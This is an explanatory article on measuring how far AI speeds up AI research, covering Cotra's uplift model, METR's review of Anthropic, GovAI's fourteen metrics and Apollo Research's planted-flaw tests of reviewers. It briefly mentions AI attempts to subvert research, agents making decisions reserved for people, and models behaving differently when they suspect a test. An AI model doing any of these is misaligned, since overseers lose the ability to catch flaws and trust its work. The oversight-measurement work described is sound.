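Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and its researchers reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal staff reports of about a twelvefold uplift from newer internal models. All of these figures are compatible with models improving only twice as fast, because much of the gain in output does not translate into better models.

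Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, traces the steps in reverse. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If better algorithms account for a share *a* of normal progress, and only that part becomes *m* times faster, then

overall pace = a × m + (1 − a)

The overall pace doubles when algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast if *a* is two thirds, or three times as fast if *a* is one half. These are the ends of the range Cotra considers reasonable, but she uses 2 to 3 times because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

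Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so making labour four times as productive only doubles the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. Making that rate two to three times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of four to nine times (2² to 3²). Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that the labour uplift would need to be about ten times.

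Other models give quite different answers.

| Source of the model | Uplift in researchers' work needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |

The definitions of uplift differ a little. Cotra's tenfold uplift means each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading, typing and everything else in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much valuable work as one person.

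Anthropic's April model implied that a twelvefold uplift would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. That estimate is too low if METR is right about the pace and the informal reports of a twelvefold uplift are accurate. But staff may be overestimating their uplift, as developers have done before, and 1.6 is well within METR's range. The results are only loosely consistent, so none of them confirms the others.

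Anthropic was merging eight times as much code, but the twofold estimate rules out an eightfold increase in how fast its models were improving. METR's range ends at 3, and even a threefold increase would be very large for a company whose earlier progress was already fast.

### What Anthropic told investors

In early November 2026, the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies file an S-1 in the United States before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in the filing, so its wording deserves more weight than a remark on stage, but the same legal risk gives a company a reason to warn about things that may never happen.

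The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that work, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

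Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's numbers make that plausible, but they are relative to the 2024–2025 average, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above the average, METR's 1.9 would be only 1.6 under the policy. However, Claude Code came out in February 2025, so AI may already have raised the average METR used, in which case 1.9 is too low. Anthropic can also meet the first condition with a forecast, because the policy's wording is "expects".

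Both conditions concern the speed of progress and its cause. A company could meet them while people still chose every experiment, if AI made the rest of the work fast enough.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

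Anthropic's public statement that this indicator was below 2 was accurate, but readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the figure was 1.97, as it was, or something much lower, such as 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

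An outside reader can also find simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that its summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey had only 16 people, so one answer was more than 6% of the total. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and judged the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

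### Fourteen metrics from GovAI

Few companies will let outsiders spend eleven weeks with their data, and such a visit produces only one estimate for one point in time. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed that companies regularly track fourteen metrics to help determine how far they have automated AI R&D, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

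| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI R&D tests; AI compared with people and mixed teams; ability to catch planned sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
| Surveys | Staff views on use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | Researchers' time; defects in AI's work at each level of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research |
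| The organisation | Number and performance of researchers; uses of compute; capital share of spending; what agents may do without approval |

The list does not include the share of code that AI writes, although the paper mentions Google's 50% figure as a sign of how widely people use AI tools. The paper could not specify what that figure measured.

**Researchers' time.** Software would record how long researchers spend on activities such as coding, analysis and oversight. Suppose a researcher who used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and two hours reviewing other people's code now spends four hours coding and 14 hours checking agents' work. Even if AI writes all the code, the record would show that the researcher still works 40 hours and that checking takes up most of the time saved on coding.

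This metric would resolve several uncertainties in the published figures. For example, a time record would show whether coding now takes closer to 17% or 95% of people's time at Anthropic, since both are possible under Kwa's model. It would also supply the number missing from estimates of how much attention reviewers give each line of code. Chan and colleagues warn that somebody still has to build the software and deal with privacy. A tracker also might not reliably distinguish between reading, thinking and waiting for an agent to finish.

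**AI use in high-stakes decisions.** A company would survey the people involved in each important decision, such as which research to prioritise, whether to start a large training run or whether to release a model. Suppose it makes 20 such decisions in three months. AI summarises the evidence for 18 and recommends an option in ten, and people follow nine of those recommendations. The company can then report that people made all 20 decisions, AI advised on half of them, and people overruled it once.

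If people overruled AI only once, its advice could have been good, or nobody could have examined it. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how much oversight people exercised and comparing the answers with the rate of defects in AI's work. An increase in both AI's role in decisions and its defects would be a much clearer warning than an increase in either alone.

**Capital share of spending.** This is the share of AI R&D spending that goes on compute:

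capital share = compute / (compute + everything else, mainly staff)

If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, its capital share is 75%. If agents then replace half the staff without adding to compute spending, the share rises to 3 / 3.5, or 86%. If the company instead keeps all its staff and doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 6 / 7, also 86%.

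The capital share is therefore easy to calculate but a poor guide to automation by itself. A record of how the company uses its compute would help distinguish these two cases, because it would show agents' work and training runs separately. The proposal combines metrics in this way throughout, because no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

### Apollo Research's tests of reviewers and decisions

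Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research distrust ratios of agent work to human work. In November 2026 they proposed that companies report on the reviewing of agents' work and the decision-making that people still do. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn their measures into a reporting standard quickly.

Their main measure of review is how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers behind them. A company might, for example, add a hidden security hole to a proposed code change and see whether it gets caught. Other industries already run similar tests. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the assessor already knows.

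Pistillo and colleagues mostly describe missed flaws as those that bypass both monitors and people, which could mean two things. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors flag 90, and staff recognise 60 of those as real problems and dismiss the other 30. Nobody notices the ten that the monitors missed. The miss rate is 10% if a flag counts as a catch, and 40% if someone has to recognise the problem. The 40% figure is more useful, because a flag that a person dismisses doesn't stop anything. Both figures may still understate the real miss rate, since people and AI models tend to behave differently when they suspect a test.

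Another measure adds up the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time until review began would have left out almost 90% of the total delay.

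The total would also grow if an incident set off more flags than people could review. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could review faster in an emergency, so the calculation mainly shows how little spare capacity there is.

They divide decisions into choosing research directions and authorising consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or a release. For research directions, companies would report automation levels for each kind of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. This would show differences that are lost in an overall index such as Anthropic's. Companies would also report how much compute agents can allocate on their own. An agent that can propose experiments but has to ask before running each one has much less control than an agent with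 a compute budget.

On authorisation, companies would list the decisions that only people may make and describe any case in which an agent made one anyway. They would also mix deliberately bad proposals with the real ones and report how many of the bad ones people rejected. This would show whether people were paying attention. The nine accepted recommendations in the earlier example can't show this, because even an inattentive reviewer could approve nine good proposals.

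### Secrecy, cost, gaming and saturation

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some metrics secret. A competitor could use a detailed breakdown of compute to learn which research Anthropic thinks is worth pursuing, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report some metrics confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. They list as good candidates AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share.

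Industry-wide figures conceal each company's numbers less well when there are few companies. If a government publishes the average capital share of two companies, each can work out the other's from its own. With three, any two could work out the third's by sharing their figures. A regulator could instead publish broad ranges, such as "between 80% and 90% at all companies", from which the public would still learn a good deal.

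Confidential reporting also leaves the public dependent on whoever sees the data. METR could not have reached its conclusion without access, but outsiders must now trust its judgement about evidence they can't examine. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full version. Pistillo and colleagues argue that voluntary access won't be enough in the long run, and the abandoned check of safety compute supports their argument. The company under assessment shouldn't be able to decide which questions remain in scope.

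Some information is less sensitive, however. Knowing that Anthropic's reviewers missed 15% of planted flaws would probably not help a competitor build a better model. A company might want to withhold that number because it would be embarrassing, but embarrassment is not a good reason for a government to allow it to do so.

The simpler measures take a moderate amount of work. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 28 person-weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's time, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who helped. That is very little for a company with about 3,500 employees. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute use and capital share relatively easy to report. Controlled comparisons between people and AI are much more expensive, because a company has to recruit experts to do the same tasks. Tracking defects in AI's work at different levels of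 oversight is harder still, so a sensible reporting rule wouldn't start with all fourteen metrics.

Companies may also game what they have to report. A company can train its models on a test, publish only its good results, or choose the definition that gives the most flattering number. The public figures for AI-written code show how much can depend on definitions. A company worried about new regulation might instead choose definitions that make its AI look less autonomous. The best remedy is for someone else to check the records, as METR did when it found the miscounted answer. Using several measures together also helps. For example, a company can reduce its reported review time by telling staff to approve changes quickly, but its reviewers will then probably miss more planted flaws.

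Even an honestly reported measure can also stop being useful if it saturates, meaning that results reach its upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. The AI-written share of code likewise becomes less useful as a measure as it approaches 100%.

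Measures of what people do should stay useful longer, because the time researchers spend, the compute that agents control and the share of bad proposals that people reject can all keep changing after AI writes every line of code. But no list of measures will stay useful forever, and Pistillo and colleagues expect the government to revise theirs. Replacing a measure can create a false jump in the results, as when Anthropic changed the classifier for its usage index. Companies should report the old and new measures side by side for a while so that readers can separate a change in method from a change in the work.

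### A fuller version of "75% of new code is AI-generated"

A few extra sentences could prevent most of the confusion about AI-written code. An imaginary company might publish the disclosure below instead of the bare percentage. Every number except the 75% is invented.

> **Unit and period.** From January to March 2026, we merged 40 million lines of new code, excluding blank lines and automatically generated files. AI wrote 30 million lines (75%), people typed 8 million, and we could not trace 2 million. In the same months of 2025, we merged 30 million lines, of which AI wrote 9 million, people typed 19 million and 2 million were untraced. **Scope.** These figures cover the whole company. The teams that develop our AI models merged 2 million lines in 2026, and AI wrote 82% of them. We do not count scripts that staff ran and discarded. **Attribution.** We credit a line to AI if it matches the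 logged output of an agent or autocomplete. If a person has rewritten more than a fifth of a passage, we credit the passage to that person. We count pasted text with no matching log as untraced. An outside auditor checked 500 changes and agreed with our attribution in 470. **Review.** Before each change merged, an engineer who had not requested it approved it. Reviewers typically spent nine minutes on a change written by an agent, and sent 18% of these changes back at least once. They missed 22 of 100 flaws we planted. **Decisions.** People chose every research project and approved every large training run and model release. In three of our 40 research projects, agents chose and ran further experiments without asking, within a fixed budget.

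With the extra numbers, a reader can conclude that AI replaced about as much human-typed code as it added to the total. AI wrote 21 million more lines than a year earlier, while people typed 11 million fewer, so the total grew by 10 million.

The disclosure would also keep readers from mistaking a company-wide figure for one about AI research. The research teams' 82% is slightly higher than the company-wide share, but readers would learn far more about autonomy from the three projects in which agents choose their own experiments. Naming those projects would be the most sensitive part of the disclosure, so the company could publish how many there are and give the details to a regulator in confidence.

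An executive could still say "75%" on an earnings call, as long as the full definition was publicly available. Google already does most of what this requires, since its researchers published the formula behind their autocomplete figures.
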